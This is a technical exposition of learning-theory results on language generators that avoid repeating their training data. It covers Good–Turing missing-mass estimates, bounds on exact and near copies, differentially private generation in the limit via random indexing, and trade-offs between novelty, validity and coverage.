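The designer of a generator meant to produce novel text may also want to avoid giving two users the same output, even when that output copies no training example. Mehrotra and colleagues guard against both kinds of repeat by drawing the n-th output from 2n/β possibilities. The n training examples and the earlier outputs together number fewer than 2n, so the new output differs from all of them with probability at least 1 − β.

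### Why a perfect sampler repeats examples

Suppose the training examples are n independent draws from a source p, and a perfect sampler draws its outputs from p as well, without using the examples. It produces each training example as often as the source does. The probability that it repeats one is therefore 1 − M, where M is the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from the sample. An item x is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p(x))ⁿ, so the average missing mass is

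$$\mathbb{E}[M]=\sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^n$$

The perfect sampler's average chance of repeating a training example is at most n times the sum of p(x)² over all items. Buller and colleagues define the collision entropy as minus the base-2 logarithm of that sum. If every possible item is rare, even a perfect sampler hardly ever repeats an example. For a billion sequences from the biased coins, the bound on the average chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, far below the bound of 10⁻⁷ that holds for any training set.

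Real sources usually have common items, and nobody knows their true probabilities. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a way to estimate the missing mass from the sample alone, and credited the formula to Alan Turing:

$$M\approx\frac{n_1}{n}$$

where n₁ is the number of items that occur exactly once. Take the sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug". It has 13 words, of which five ("cat", "mat", "and", "dog" and "rug") occur once. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next word from the same source will be new with probability 5/13, or about 38%. The word frequencies in the sentence would put that probability at zero.

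This works because a word removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next word. The removed word is missing from the other 12 with probability 5/13, since five of the 13 words occur only once. The next word is compared with all 13 words, and a word is slightly more likely to be missing from 12 words than from 13, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) derive a longer series that nearly removes this bias. It gives 36% for the same sentence, but they found that its estimates generally vary too much from sample to sample to be practical. They then used a search program to find other estimators, whose mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's.

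Good applied the estimate to several collections. The figures for Shakespeare come from Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*.

| Sample | Size | Items that occur once | Estimated chance that the next item is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in American newspapers | 43,989 | 2,976 | 7% |
| Nouns in an essay by Macaulay | 8,045 | 990 | 12% |
| Words in Shakespeare's known works | 884,647 | 14,376 | 1.6% |
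| Chess openings (first six moves) | 385 | 126 | 33% |

The chance of drawing something new would fall further as sampling continued. Efron and Thisted estimated that another 884,647 words by Shakespeare would include about 11,460 he hadn't used before. That is fewer than the 14,376 expected at a constant rate of 1.6%, because some of the new words would recur.

A perfect sampler of newspaper words would repeat a word from the sample about 93% of the time, which is harmless for single words. Long passages are mostly unique, so their missing mass is much closer to one. But if 99% of a billion training passages occurred once and the rest were recurring texts such as software licences, prayers and song lyrics, the estimated missing mass would still be only 0.99. A perfect sampler would then copy a training passage exactly about 1% of the time, which is ten billion times the target of 10⁻¹².

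Matching the source and never repeating a training example can therefore conflict. A generator that never repeats must give those recurring texts zero probability, although the source gives them about 1%. It must spread that 1% over other outputs, making them more common than they are in the source. The two aims are nearly compatible only when the missing mass is close to one.

The estimate is accurate enough to reveal a conflict of this size. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its expected squared error is at most 0.6179/n for any source, so its typical error is at most about 0.79/√n. For a billion passages that is about 0.000025, which is much smaller than 1% but much larger than 10⁻¹². The estimate is less reliable when the missing mass is tiny, because a small absolute error can then be a large proportion of the answer. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite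 urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can make the proportional error approach zero for every source.

### Counting near copies

The bounds so far cover only exact matches. Suppose a program's list contains 10²¹ strings, each consisting of the same page of a novel followed by a different 21-digit number. If the training data includes a billion of these strings, a random draw matches one exactly with probability 10⁻¹², but every output reproduces the page.

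To cover near copies, the count must include every string within the chosen distance of a training example. For a passage of L tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens and at most r substitutions, the number of such strings is

$$B=\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{L}{i}(V-1)^i$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose i positions, and (V − 1)ⁱ counts the ways to replace the tokens at those positions. With 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and up to five substitutions, B is about 6.6 × 10²⁹. Nearly all of these strings have exactly five substitutions. Also allowing insertions and deletions would add more strings.

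There are n examples, so the probability of a near copy is at most

$$n\,B\cdot 2^{-H_{\min}}$$

Counting near copies as matches raises the min-entropy needed for the same bound by log₂ B, or about 99 bits. With a billion examples, the bound exceeds one, and is therefore uninformative, if the min-entropy is below about 129 bits. The 70 bits that were enough for exact matches now give a bound of more than 10¹⁷. Getting back to a bound of 10⁻¹² takes about 169 bits, or 3.4 bits per token.

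Fifty tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary have about 780 bits of entropy, so the bound remains extremely small for them. Fluent prose is much more predictable. In the tests on newer books by the same authors, the highest probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, or 70 to 90 bits. At that level, the near-copy bound gives no guarantee.

Near copies may still be unlikely when the bound is empty. Almost all of the 6.6 × 10²⁹ neighbours are nonsense, and a program that draws only from a list of valid outputs will never produce those. If each position had ten acceptable substitutes, a passage would have about 2 × 10¹¹ valid neighbours, and meeting the limit of 10⁻¹² would require about 107 bits instead of 169. But this calculation depends on how many valid outputs lie close to each example, which cannot be determined from the size of the list.

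### Models that have seen the examples

The n/N bound applies only when the output is drawn independently of the training examples. A trained model does not meet this condition, because training adjusts its weights to make those examples more probable.

For example, suppose a source draws uniformly from 10²¹ strings, and a program stores a training set of a billion strings from this source and outputs one of them at random. Over many programs, each with a fresh training set, the outputs would be uniform over all 10²¹ strings, with a min-entropy of about 70 bits. Putting N = 10²¹ into the bound gives a match probability of 10⁻¹², but the true probability is one because each program outputs only strings from its training set.

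The mistake is to average over training sets. With the training set fixed, this program has only a billion possible outputs and a min-entropy of about 30 bits, and the bound correctly gives a limit of one. In this form the inequality holds for any model, because it only adds up the probabilities of n outputs. But it is rarely useful for a trained model, because the most likely output may be a memorised passage. If, after some prompt, a model gives each token of a fifty-token passage a probability of 0.99, the min-entropy is at most about 0.7 bits. With a billion training examples, the bound is then far above one and sets no limit.

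A developer who wants to rely on chance therefore has to build the random draw into the generator.

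## Generating unseen strings by drawing a random index

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) poses an abstract problem in which a generator must produce strings that are valid and new. Three papers from 2026 add differential privacy to this problem, and all use a random draw to keep training strings out of the output.

### Generation in the limit

In this problem a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all correct programs. The generator has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and presents its strings one at a time. The order is up to the adversary, and repeats are allowed, but every string of K must appear eventually. After each example the generator outputs a string of its own, and nobody tells it whether the string was right. If Sₜ is the set of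 strings presented by step t, the output aₜ is correct when

$$a_t\in K\setminus S_t$$

A generator succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are correct.

Without the novelty requirement, the problem would be trivial. A generator could repeat the latest example, which is always valid, and be correct from the first step without learning anything. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) also requires novelty, with a loss function that counts a repeated example as an error, just like an invalid string. This requirement is also why the languages must be infinite, since a generator would eventually run out of new strings from a finite one.

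Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can generate in the limit from any countable list of candidates. Earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that the apparently similar task of naming K is impossible for most lists. For example, suppose the candidates are arithmetic progressions and the examples so far are 5 and 12. Then K contains 19, 26, 33 and so on, whether its step is 7 or 1 and wherever it starts, so the generator can output these numbers without ever finding out which progression K is.

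For general lists, the algorithm looks for "critical" candidates, which contain all the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. Taking the first candidate that contains all the examples would not always work, because it might contain all of K plus other strings, and no example would ever rule it out. At step t the algorithm takes the last critical candidate among the first t on the list. From some step on, K itself is critical, and any critical candidate further down the list lies inside K, so all its strings are valid. The algorithm then goes through the chosen candidate's strings in a fixed order and outputs the first one that is not in Sₜ, so it never repeats a string it has received.

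### Why a private generator cannot skip the examples

Skipping strings that appear in the data can reveal the data. Suppose the only candidate is the set of even numbers and the examples are 2, 4 and 6. The algorithm outputs 8, so anyone who knows the rule can infer that 2, 4 and 6 were all examples. If 10 replaces 4 in the data, the algorithm outputs 4 instead. Changing one example moves the probability of outputting 4 from zero to one, so the algorithm is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε.

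Adding randomness does not resolve the conflict. Take any generator A with pure differential privacy, meaning that δ = 0, and suppose that on dataset S it outputs some new string y with probability p > 0. Replace one example in S with y and call the result S′. The two datasets are neighbours, so

$$\Pr[A(S')=y]\;\ge\;e^{-\varepsilon}\,p\;>\;0$$

On S′, however, y is a training example, so no design can reduce the probability of a repeat to zero. With ε = 1, putting a string into the data can lower the probability of generating it by at most 63%. Wang and Ye (2026) note in *Private Uniform Language Generation* that a purely private generator must therefore have some chance of failure.

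A differentially private generator with positive δ can avoid its training examples entirely, but only if every output is improbable. If a string y has probability zero whenever it is in the training data, and probability p when it is not, differential privacy requires p ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. The same limit applies to every string, so there must be at least 1/δ possible outputs, or about nine billion with VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

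In both cases the remedy is to spread the output over so many strings that each one is unlikely to be generated, whether or not it is in the training data.

### A random index from 1 to 2ⁿ

Li and colleagues study a version of the problem without an adversary. The n examples are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and a string is valid if that distribution can produce it. The algorithm outputs one string, and its error is the probability that the string is invalid or repeats an example. Their purely private algorithm has four steps:

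1. Use the examples to give each of the first f candidate languages a score.
2. Pick a language at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε × score/2).
3. Draw a whole number j uniformly from 1 to 2ⁿ, without using the examples.
4. Output the j-th string of the chosen language.

By design, replacing one example changes each score by at most 1, so it changes each language's weight in step 2 by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights changes by at most the same factor, so the probability of picking a given language changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Steps 3 and 4 are post-processing because they don't use the examples again, so the output is as private as the choice of language.

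Because the draw in step 3 does not use the examples, the n/N bound for a uniform draw applies with N = 2ⁿ, whichever language step 2 picked:

$$\Pr[\text{the output is an example}]\;\le\;\frac{n}{2^{n}}$$

With 30 examples the limit is 30/1,073,741,824, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

The bound does not contain ε, so weakening the privacy guarantee does not make repeats more likely. Ten copies of a string in the training data weaken its privacy protection considerably, as the bounds for VaultGemma showed, but they make a repeat no more likely than a single copy would, because they occupy only one of the 2ⁿ positions.

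A range of 2ⁿ is far larger than is needed for novelty in practice, and it makes the outputs very long. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ binary strings are shorter than n − 10 bits, so more than 99.9% of the first 2ⁿ strings in any language are at least that long. With a million examples, the output would almost always be at least 125 kilobytes. Li and colleagues chose this range so that the chance of a repeat shrinks exponentially with n, and they do not study running time. With a billion examples, drawing from 10²¹ strings would be enough for a match probability of 10⁻¹².

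### The three terms of the error bound

Novelty is useless if the chosen language contains invalid strings, and this risk accounts for most of the error. A candidate is good if all its strings are valid and bad otherwise. Suppose all possible strings are listed in a fixed order, and the designer knows a number W such that every bad candidate has an invalid string among the first W. Li and colleagues call such a number a public witness bound, because the invalid string is a witness that the candidate is bad.

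When W is known, we score each candidate by counting how often each of its strings among the first W occurs in the data and taking the smallest count. A bad candidate scores zero because its invalid string never occurs. A good candidate scores around nm or more, where m is the probability of its rarest string among the first W, so it soon outscores the bad candidates as n grows.

The bound applies once the first good candidate on the list, called the target, is among the f that the algorithm considers. With m calculated for the target,

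$$\text{error}\;\le\;W e^{-nm/8}\;+\;f\,e^{-\varepsilon nm/4}\;+\;n\,2^{-n}$$

The sampling term, We^(−nm/8), bounds the chance that any of the target's strings among the first W occurs too rarely in the data. Each of these strings occurs at least nm times on average. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that a given one occurs fewer than nm/2 times is at most e^(−nm/8). Adding this up over at most W strings gives the term.

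The privacy term, fe^(−εnm/4), bounds the chance of choosing a bad candidate language when the data are typical. In that case, the target scores at least nm/2 and every bad candidate scores zero, so the weights in step 2 make each bad candidate at most e^(−ε(nm/2)/2) = e^(−εnm/4) times as likely as the target. The factor f appears because there are fewer than f bad candidates. The last term, n2⁻ⁿ, is the chance of a repeat.

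Li and colleagues work through an example in which the strings are the positive integers and there are two candidates. One consists of 1 and the multiples of 3, and the other of 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. The true source produces 1 with probability 3/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 6 with probability 1/16, and each further multiple of 3 half as often as the last. The second candidate is bad, and its first invalid string is 4, so W = 4. The target's strings up to 4 are 1 and 3, so m = 1/8. With f = 2 the bound becomes 4e^(−n/64) + 2e^(−εn/32) + n2⁻ⁿ:

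| Examples | Sampling term | Privacy term, ε = 1 | Privacy term, ε = 0.1 | Repeat term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.088 | 1.5 | 7.9 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 500 | 0.0016 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.42 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |
| 1,000 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.088 | 9.3 × 10⁻²⁹⁹ |

With 30 examples, a repeat is already very unlikely, but the full bound exceeds one, so it guarantees nothing about validity. At ε = 1, privacy adds little to the error that sampling alone could cause. At ε = 0.1, the privacy term is by far the largest when there are 100 or more examples.

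Some of this cost is unavoidable, and the reason is the novelty requirement. The number 1 belongs to both candidates, so a generator that always answered 1 would never output anything invalid. But 1 is almost certain to be in the data, so the generator has to choose between the multiples of 3 and the numbers 4, 7, 10 and so on. Li and colleagues consider two sources, the one above and its mirror image on the other candidate. They prove that on at least one of them, any ε-private generator has an error of at least

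$$\frac{1}{3}\Bigl(1-\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{4}\Bigr)^{n}$$

At ε = 0.1 and 100 examples, this is 3%. Without privacy, the same formula gives 10⁻¹³. The upper and lower bounds are far apart at these sample sizes, but both fall exponentially in n, at a rate roughly proportional to ε when ε is small.

### When the designer does not know W

The examples cannot reveal W, because an invalid string and a very rare valid one can both be missing from the data. Li and colleagues therefore use a score that gives partial credit for depth. For each depth ℓ, they take the candidate's strings among the first ℓ and find the smallest count, as before, but cap it at gℓ/(ℓ + 1), where the designer chooses the number g. The score is the largest capped count over all depths.

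Let w be the smallest depth by which every bad candidate has had an invalid string. A bad candidate then scores at most g(w − 1)/w. If each of the target's strings among the first w occurs at least g times, the target scores at least gw/(w + 1) and so leads by at least g/(w(w + 1)). With g = 100 and w = 4, the bad candidates score at most 75 and the target at least 80. If the designer had known that W = 4, the same data would have given a lead of at least 100 instead of 5.

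The repeat term does not change, and the sampling term keeps its form, with w in place of W. The privacy term becomes

$$f\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon g}{2w(w+1)}\Big)$$

The guarantee requires g to be at most nm/2, where m is now the probability of the target's rarest string among the first w. The designer doesn't know m either, so the safe choice is to let g grow more slowly than n. The error can then fall at any rate slower than exponential, such as e^(−n/log n), but not exponentially.

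This limit applies to all purely private generators, at least for finite lists that contain two languages with only finitely many strings in common. Li and colleagues illustrate the proof with two such languages, one containing the odd-numbered strings and the other containing string 1 and the even-numbered strings. Source D produces all the odd-numbered strings. Source D′ agrees with D on the first ℓ strings but spreads the remaining probability, t, over the other language. With enough data from D′, all the odd-numbered strings that D′ can produce will have appeared, so every valid new output is even-numbered and would be invalid under D.

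A non-private generator can switch as soon as one even-numbered string appears in the data. A purely private one must react more gradually, because the probability of any outcome under D′ is at most (1 + t(e^ε − 1))ⁿ times its probability under D. With t = 0.001, ε = 1 and 1,000 examples, the factor is about 5.6. A generator that almost always gave an even-numbered answer under D′ would therefore do so at least about 18% of the time under D, where that answer is wrong. As ℓ grows, t shrinks towards zero and the two sources become harder to tell apart.

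A small positive δ removes this obstacle. Li and colleagues add normally distributed noise to the scores and pick the candidate with the highest noisy score. The error then falls exponentially again, as long as δ shrinks more slowly than exponentially. A δ of 1/n² meets both this condition and the usual privacy standard. Some lists of candidates need no public bound even with δ = 0. For example, if all the candidates share an infinite set of strings, the generator can draw from that set whenever at least one candidate is good. Li and colleagues leave open exactly which lists need a bound.

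### An endless stream of outputs

Li and colleagues' algorithm outputs one string. Mehrotra and colleagues return to the original game, in which an adversary chooses the examples and the generator outputs a string after each one, forever. Their privacy guarantee covers the entire sequence of outputs. If one example in the stream changes, the probability of any set of output sequences changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This is harder than guaranteeing privacy for one output, because each use of the data consumes some of the privacy budget.

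Their algorithm therefore consults the examples more and more rarely, at steps 1, 64, 729, 4,096 and so on, the sixth powers of whole numbers. At the k-th consultation it takes the first k candidates, counts how many examples so far lie outside each, and adds random noise with a scale of k³/ε₀ to each count. Replacing one example changes each of the k counts by at most 1, so the privacy cost of the consultation is k divided by k³/ε₀, or ε₀/k². The costs of infinitely many consultations have a finite sum:

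$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\varepsilon_0}{k^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\varepsilon_0$$

Setting ε₀ = 6ε/π² makes the total exactly ε. The noise grows, but it becomes negligible relative to the number of examples, which is k⁶ by then.

Candidates that miss too many examples move down a priority order. The algorithm takes candidates in this order and keeps only the strings they all share, stopping before the shared set becomes finite. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that these candidates eventually include K. From then on, every string in the shared set is valid, although the algorithm never determines which candidate is K.

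The remaining step is to draw an unseen string from the shared set. By the earlier argument, drawing the n-th output from the first 2n/β strings keeps the chance of a repeat at or below β. But a fixed β is not enough for success in the limit, since with β = 1% the guarantee would allow an average of one repeat per hundred outputs forever.

Mehrotra and colleagues solve this by letting the range grow faster. At step t the algorithm draws from the first 200t³ strings of the shared set. The examples and earlier outputs together number fewer than 2t, so

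$$\Pr[\text{repeat at step } t]\;\le\;\frac{2t}{200t^3}=\frac{1}{100t^2}$$

Over all steps, these limits add up to π²/600, or about 0.016, so the expected number of repeats in the whole infinite run is no larger than that. If infinitely many repeats had positive probability, the expected number would be infinite. So with probability one there are only finitely many repeats, and every output after the last one is new. This argument is the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. The same sum shows that the chance of any repeat is at most about 1.6%, and the chance of one after step 1,000 is less than 0.001%.

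The lemma requires the limits to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the algorithm drew from only 2t² strings, the limit at step t would be 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the lemma would not apply.

This construction is consistent with the rule that a purely private generator can never exclude a repeat, because a repeat remains possible at every step. In almost every run, though, the repeats eventually stop. The index can also come from a range much smaller than 2ⁿ. At step one billion, the algorithm draws from 2 × 10²⁹ strings, so the index takes 98 bits instead of a billion, and the chance of a repeat is still at most 10⁻²⁰.

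Privacy therefore does not change which countable lists allow generation in the limit, but it can increase the number of examples a generator needs. Li, Raman and Tewari measure the difficulty of a list by its closure dimension, d. The closure of a set of examples is the set of strings shared by every candidate that contains those examples, and d is the largest number of distinct examples whose closure is finite. Without privacy, d + 1 distinct examples are enough for any target on the list. For a list of k candidates, Mehrotra and colleagues give a private algorithm that needs about d + k/ε examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that for some lists no private algorithm can do substantially better, even if it only has to output one string and succeed two times in three. For some lists of 100 candidates with ε = 0.1, the number of examples needed could rise from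 one to on the order of a thousand.

Privacy restricts naming the language much more than it restricts generating from it. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no purely private algorithm can name the language in the adversarial game if two candidates share infinitely many strings and one of them has only finitely many that the other lacks. The whole numbers from 1 and the whole numbers from 2 are such a pair. A generator can avoid this difficulty by drawing from the numbers they share. If the examples are instead independent random draws, private naming is possible for exactly the same lists of candidates as non-private naming. Li and colleagues likewise find that, with random examples, requiring privacy at any fixed ε does not change the known speed of learning the best candidate.

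### Excluding every example by accepting a positive δ

Wang and Ye require more of the generator than the other two papers do. After it receives a fixed number of distinct examples, it must, with probability one, output an infinite set of valid strings that contains none of those examples. This is impossible under pure privacy, so Wang and Ye allow a positive δ.

Suppose a private algorithm has already chosen an infinite set of valid strings, some of which may be examples. Deleting the examples from the whole set would leave gaps that reveal them, so Wang and Ye number the strings and divide them into b infinite parts, putting every b-th string in the same part. They pick one part at random, delete any examples it contains, and output the rest of that part.

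For example, let the set be all positive integers and let b = 4. The parts are {1, 5, 9, …}, {2, 6, 10, …}, {3, 7, 11, …} and {4, 8, 12, …}. If 7 is in the data and the draw picks the part that contains it, the output is 3, 11, 15 and so on. Anyone who knows the original set can see the gap and infer that 7 was in the data. If the draw picks any other part, the output is the same whether or not 7 was in the data.

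Replacing one example affects at most two strings, the one removed and the one added. The draw picks a part containing either of them with probability at most 2/b, so for a fixed set, the output probabilities on neighbouring datasets differ by at most 2/b. But the set also depends on the data, through the earlier private choice. Combining the two steps multiplies the difference by e^ε, so the whole procedure adds at most 2e^ε/b to δ. With ε = 1, keeping this addition below 10⁻¹⁰ requires about 54 billion parts.

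The deletion replaces a small risk of repeating a training example with an equally small risk of revealing one through a gap in the output. Both risks equal the probability that the part picked contains an example. Since each example lies in at most one part, this probability is at most n/b, or about 0.002% for a million examples and 54 billion parts. Whether the deletion is worthwhile depends on whom the guarantee should protect. A user who fears receiving a copy can be certain of not getting one, but a person whose data are in the training set might prefer that the examples had no effect on the output.

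The harder part is choosing the infinite set privately. The closure of the examples would work if privacy weren't required, because all its strings are certain to be valid, but replacing one example can change it drastically. Wang and Ye consider which strings remain certain to be valid after discarding any t of the examples, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This gives a sequence of shrinking sets, which the algorithm groups into consecutive blocks so that all the sets in a block lead to the same output. Replacing an example moves the ends of a block by at most one place, so a long block remains and still gives the same output. The algorithm picks a block at random and strongly favours long ones. The small chance of picking a short, unstable block is part of δ.

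This works only for some lists. Intersections of candidate languages can form a tree of infinite sets, in which every branch lies inside the set it grows from and the branches at each fork share only finitely many strings. No infinite output is valid for all the branches at a fork, so the generator must use its examples to choose some of them, although any one example can affect the choice only slightly. Wang and Ye call the maximum depth of such a tree the nested branching dimension. They prove that private generation from a fixed number of examples is possible exactly when both this dimension and the closure dimension are finite.

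The number of examples needed is much less certain. Their algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with the nested branching dimension, but their lower bound grows only with the dimension's iterated logarithm, which is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to reach 1. For a dimension of 65,536, the iterated logarithm is 4.

For some countable lists, the closure dimension is 1 and the nested branching dimension is infinite. Two distinct examples are enough for these lists without privacy, but no fixed number of examples is enough under the guarantee that Wang and Ye require. Mehrotra and colleagues' algorithm can still generate from these lists in the limit, because it is allowed to use more examples for some targets than for others and to make a finite number of mistakes.

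## What a generator gives up to be novel

A program that draws its output from a large enough set will almost never repeat a training example, but the output may be useless, like a page of random letters. Novelty becomes difficult when each output must also be valid, when the outputs together must cover much of the language, or when they should resemble what the source usually produces.

### New and valid but untypical

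Suppose the language consists of all binary strings, listed from shortest to longest, and the source flips a coin before each bit to decide whether to stop. Its strings average one bit, and the longest of 1,000 examples will usually have about ten. With that many examples, the random index of Li and colleagues ranges up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the output is almost always a string of at least 990 random bits. It counts as valid because the source could produce it, but the probability that the source produces any string that long is about 10⁻²⁹⁸.

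A smaller range brings the output closer to the examples. With the 2n/β strings that Mehrotra and colleagues use, and β = 1%, the program would choose among 200,000 strings, most of them 15 to 17 bits long. But part of the gap comes from requiring novelty. The 1,000 examples will include nearly every string of up to three bits and most four-bit strings, so only about 3% of the source's further output would be new (the missing mass). Any generator that never repeats an example has to avoid the strings that make up the other 97%.

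*Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) comes closest to formally requiring typical outputs. It sorts strings into groups and requires the generator to produce members of each group about as often as they occur among the distinct examples seen so far. If a third of the distinct examples are pictures of cats, about a third of the output must be new pictures of cats. A generator can meet this requirement for any countable list of languages and any finite number of non-overlapping groups.

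With infinitely many groups, the requirement can conflict with novelty. Suppose binary strings are grouped by length, and the examples so far are all 31 strings of up to four bits, including the empty one. Sixteen of them have four bits, so about half the output should too, but there are no new four-bit strings left. The same problem recurs each time the examples include every string of another length.

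### Data that match no known language

A generator also needs some way to tell which unseen strings are valid. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, studied what happens without one. The source can be any that produces infinitely many strings, and the generator fails, as in the problem that Li and colleagues study, if its output is invalid or repeats an example. For any generator and any constant ε between 0 and 1, however small, there is a source for which

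$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon$$

at infinitely many sample sizes. (This ε is unrelated to the privacy parameter.)

More training data does not always help a generator produce valid new strings. Suppose all strings are divided into blocks of 100, and the source uses exactly one string from each block, chosen at random beforehand. The training data reveals the valid string in some blocks, but those strings are no longer new. In any other block, a guess is right with probability 1/100. Averaged over all such sources, every generator therefore fails to produce a valid new string at least 99% of the time.

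Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju prove that two conditions on the generator's list of candidate languages make failure exponentially unlikely:

1. At least one candidate contains only valid strings.
2. There is a number i such that every candidate with any invalid strings has one among its own first i strings.

The probability of failure is then at most c·e^(−Cn) for n examples, where the constants c and C depend on the source and the list. The source may also produce infinitely many strings that belong to no candidate.

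For instance, suppose the strings are the positive integers and the two candidates are the set of even numbers and the set of multiples of 5. The source produces every even number and every power of 3, and it produces 2 with probability 1/10. All even numbers are valid, so the first condition holds. The first multiple of 5 is 5, which the source never produces, so the second condition holds with i = 1. A generator can choose the candidate whose first number has appeared in the data and output a new member of it. It fails only if 2 has not appeared after n examples, which has probability 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.003% for n = 100.

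Every finite list meets the second condition, because i can be the largest position at which any faulty candidate first goes wrong. An infinite list may not meet it, for example if we add, for every k, a candidate that consists of the first k even numbers followed by all larger multiples of 5. These candidates go wrong later and later, so no single i covers them all. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju show that, for some infinite lists, every deterministic generator has a source that meets only the first condition and on which the generator's failure probability keeps returning to about 1/2 or more, however many examples it receives.

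### Covering the whole language

A generator's output can be valid and novel yet cover only a tiny part of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English generator that writes "this generator is good", then "this generator is very good", and adds another "very" each time.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most lists of candidates, a generator cannot cover every unseen valid string without also producing invalid ones. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each k, the set of integers from −k upwards. No finite set of examples can show whether numbers below the smallest example are valid. If the smallest so far is −50, a generator that includes lower numbers risks producing invalid output, and one that leaves them out may miss infinitely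 many valid numbers.

In the general proof, full coverage would make it possible to name the language. Suppose a generator's support were exactly the set of unseen valid strings. Checking whether a string is in the support would then reveal whether it is in the target language K. Comparing K with each candidate, string by string, would eventually rule out every wrong one. But Gold and Angluin showed that naming K is impossible for most lists of candidates. The argument requires a support that a program can check, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that this is possible for any generator that produces one token at a time, including language models.

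This theorem has limited practical force because it treats all strings a model can produce alike, however improbable. A language model sampled without truncation gives every string some probability, so it covers the whole language and must sometimes produce invalid strings, but the theorem does not bound how often. Coverage and validity also become compatible if the training data include invalid strings labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this for every countable list and suggest that feedback given to language models after their main training may have a similar effect.

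### Covering a fixed share

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, ask only for a fixed share of the language. They list the strings of K in some order, such as order of importance, and define the lower density of the generator's output as

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\;\frac{\text{number of the first } N \text{ strings of } K \text{ that the generator ever outputs}}{N}$$

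The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can have density zero in the target language K, because the algorithm keeps moving to smaller languages to keep its output valid. Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm guaranteed a density of 1/8 for every countable list of languages. They then raised this to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). If all the examples ever shown together have density α in K, the guaranteed density is α/2.

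No deterministic generator can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows K. At almost every step, the adversary can present the first string in the order that neither side has used, taking half the strings before the generator reaches them. The generator loses this half because its output must be novel; if it were allowed to repeat examples, it could copy those strings. Cai and colleagues give a shorter proof of the 1/2 guarantee, which other researchers have formalised in the proof checker Lean. They also show that a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, against an adversary that fixes its order in advance.

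A generator with high density can still leave large gaps. If it outputs every positive integer except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k, it misses only about 0.02% of the first million. Its density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei require good coverage in every sufficiently long interval and prove that, for some lists, no eventually valid generator can provide it. If nearby positions represent similar texts, such a gap could be an entire subject that the generator rarely covers.

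### Letting some outputs repeat

Forbidding all repeats would also forbid quotation, which users sometimes want. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) gives this as a reason to relax the rule. Under γ-novelty, at every step, at least a fraction γ of the distinct strings generated so far must have been new when first generated. With γ = 1 every output must be new, and with γ = 0 there is no restriction.

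For any γ below 1, Strauss and colleagues construct a generator that eventually outputs every string of K, while the share of invalid strings in its output falls to zero. At most steps it follows a routine based on Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm, which produces new strings and, after some point, only valid ones. At rare "exploration" steps it outputs the first string it has not yet generated from a list of all possible strings. This string may be invalid or repeat an example. For γ = 0.99, exploring at steps 128, 256, 512 and so on is rare enough, and it makes only 13 of the first million outputs exploratory.

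The table shows the share of K that a generator can guarantee under each rule. In the last column, the examples ever shown make up a steady 10% of K.

| Repeats | Invalid outputs | Examples cover all of K | Examples cover 10% of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Finitely many | 50% | 5% |
| None | Infinitely many, but increasingly rare | 50% | 90% |
| A fixed share | Finitely many | 100% | 10% |
| A fixed share | Infinitely many, but increasingly rare | 100% | 100% |

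Allowing even 1% of outputs to repeat examples thus removes the 50% ceiling when the examples cover all of K. When the examples cover little of K, allowing rare invalid outputs helps much more, because exploration eventually finds the strings that the examples leave out. This can take a very long time. On the schedule above, the hundredth exploratory output comes at step 2¹⁰⁶, or about 8 × 10³¹. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires timely coverage and finds strong impossibility results for generators that must avoid invalid outputs.

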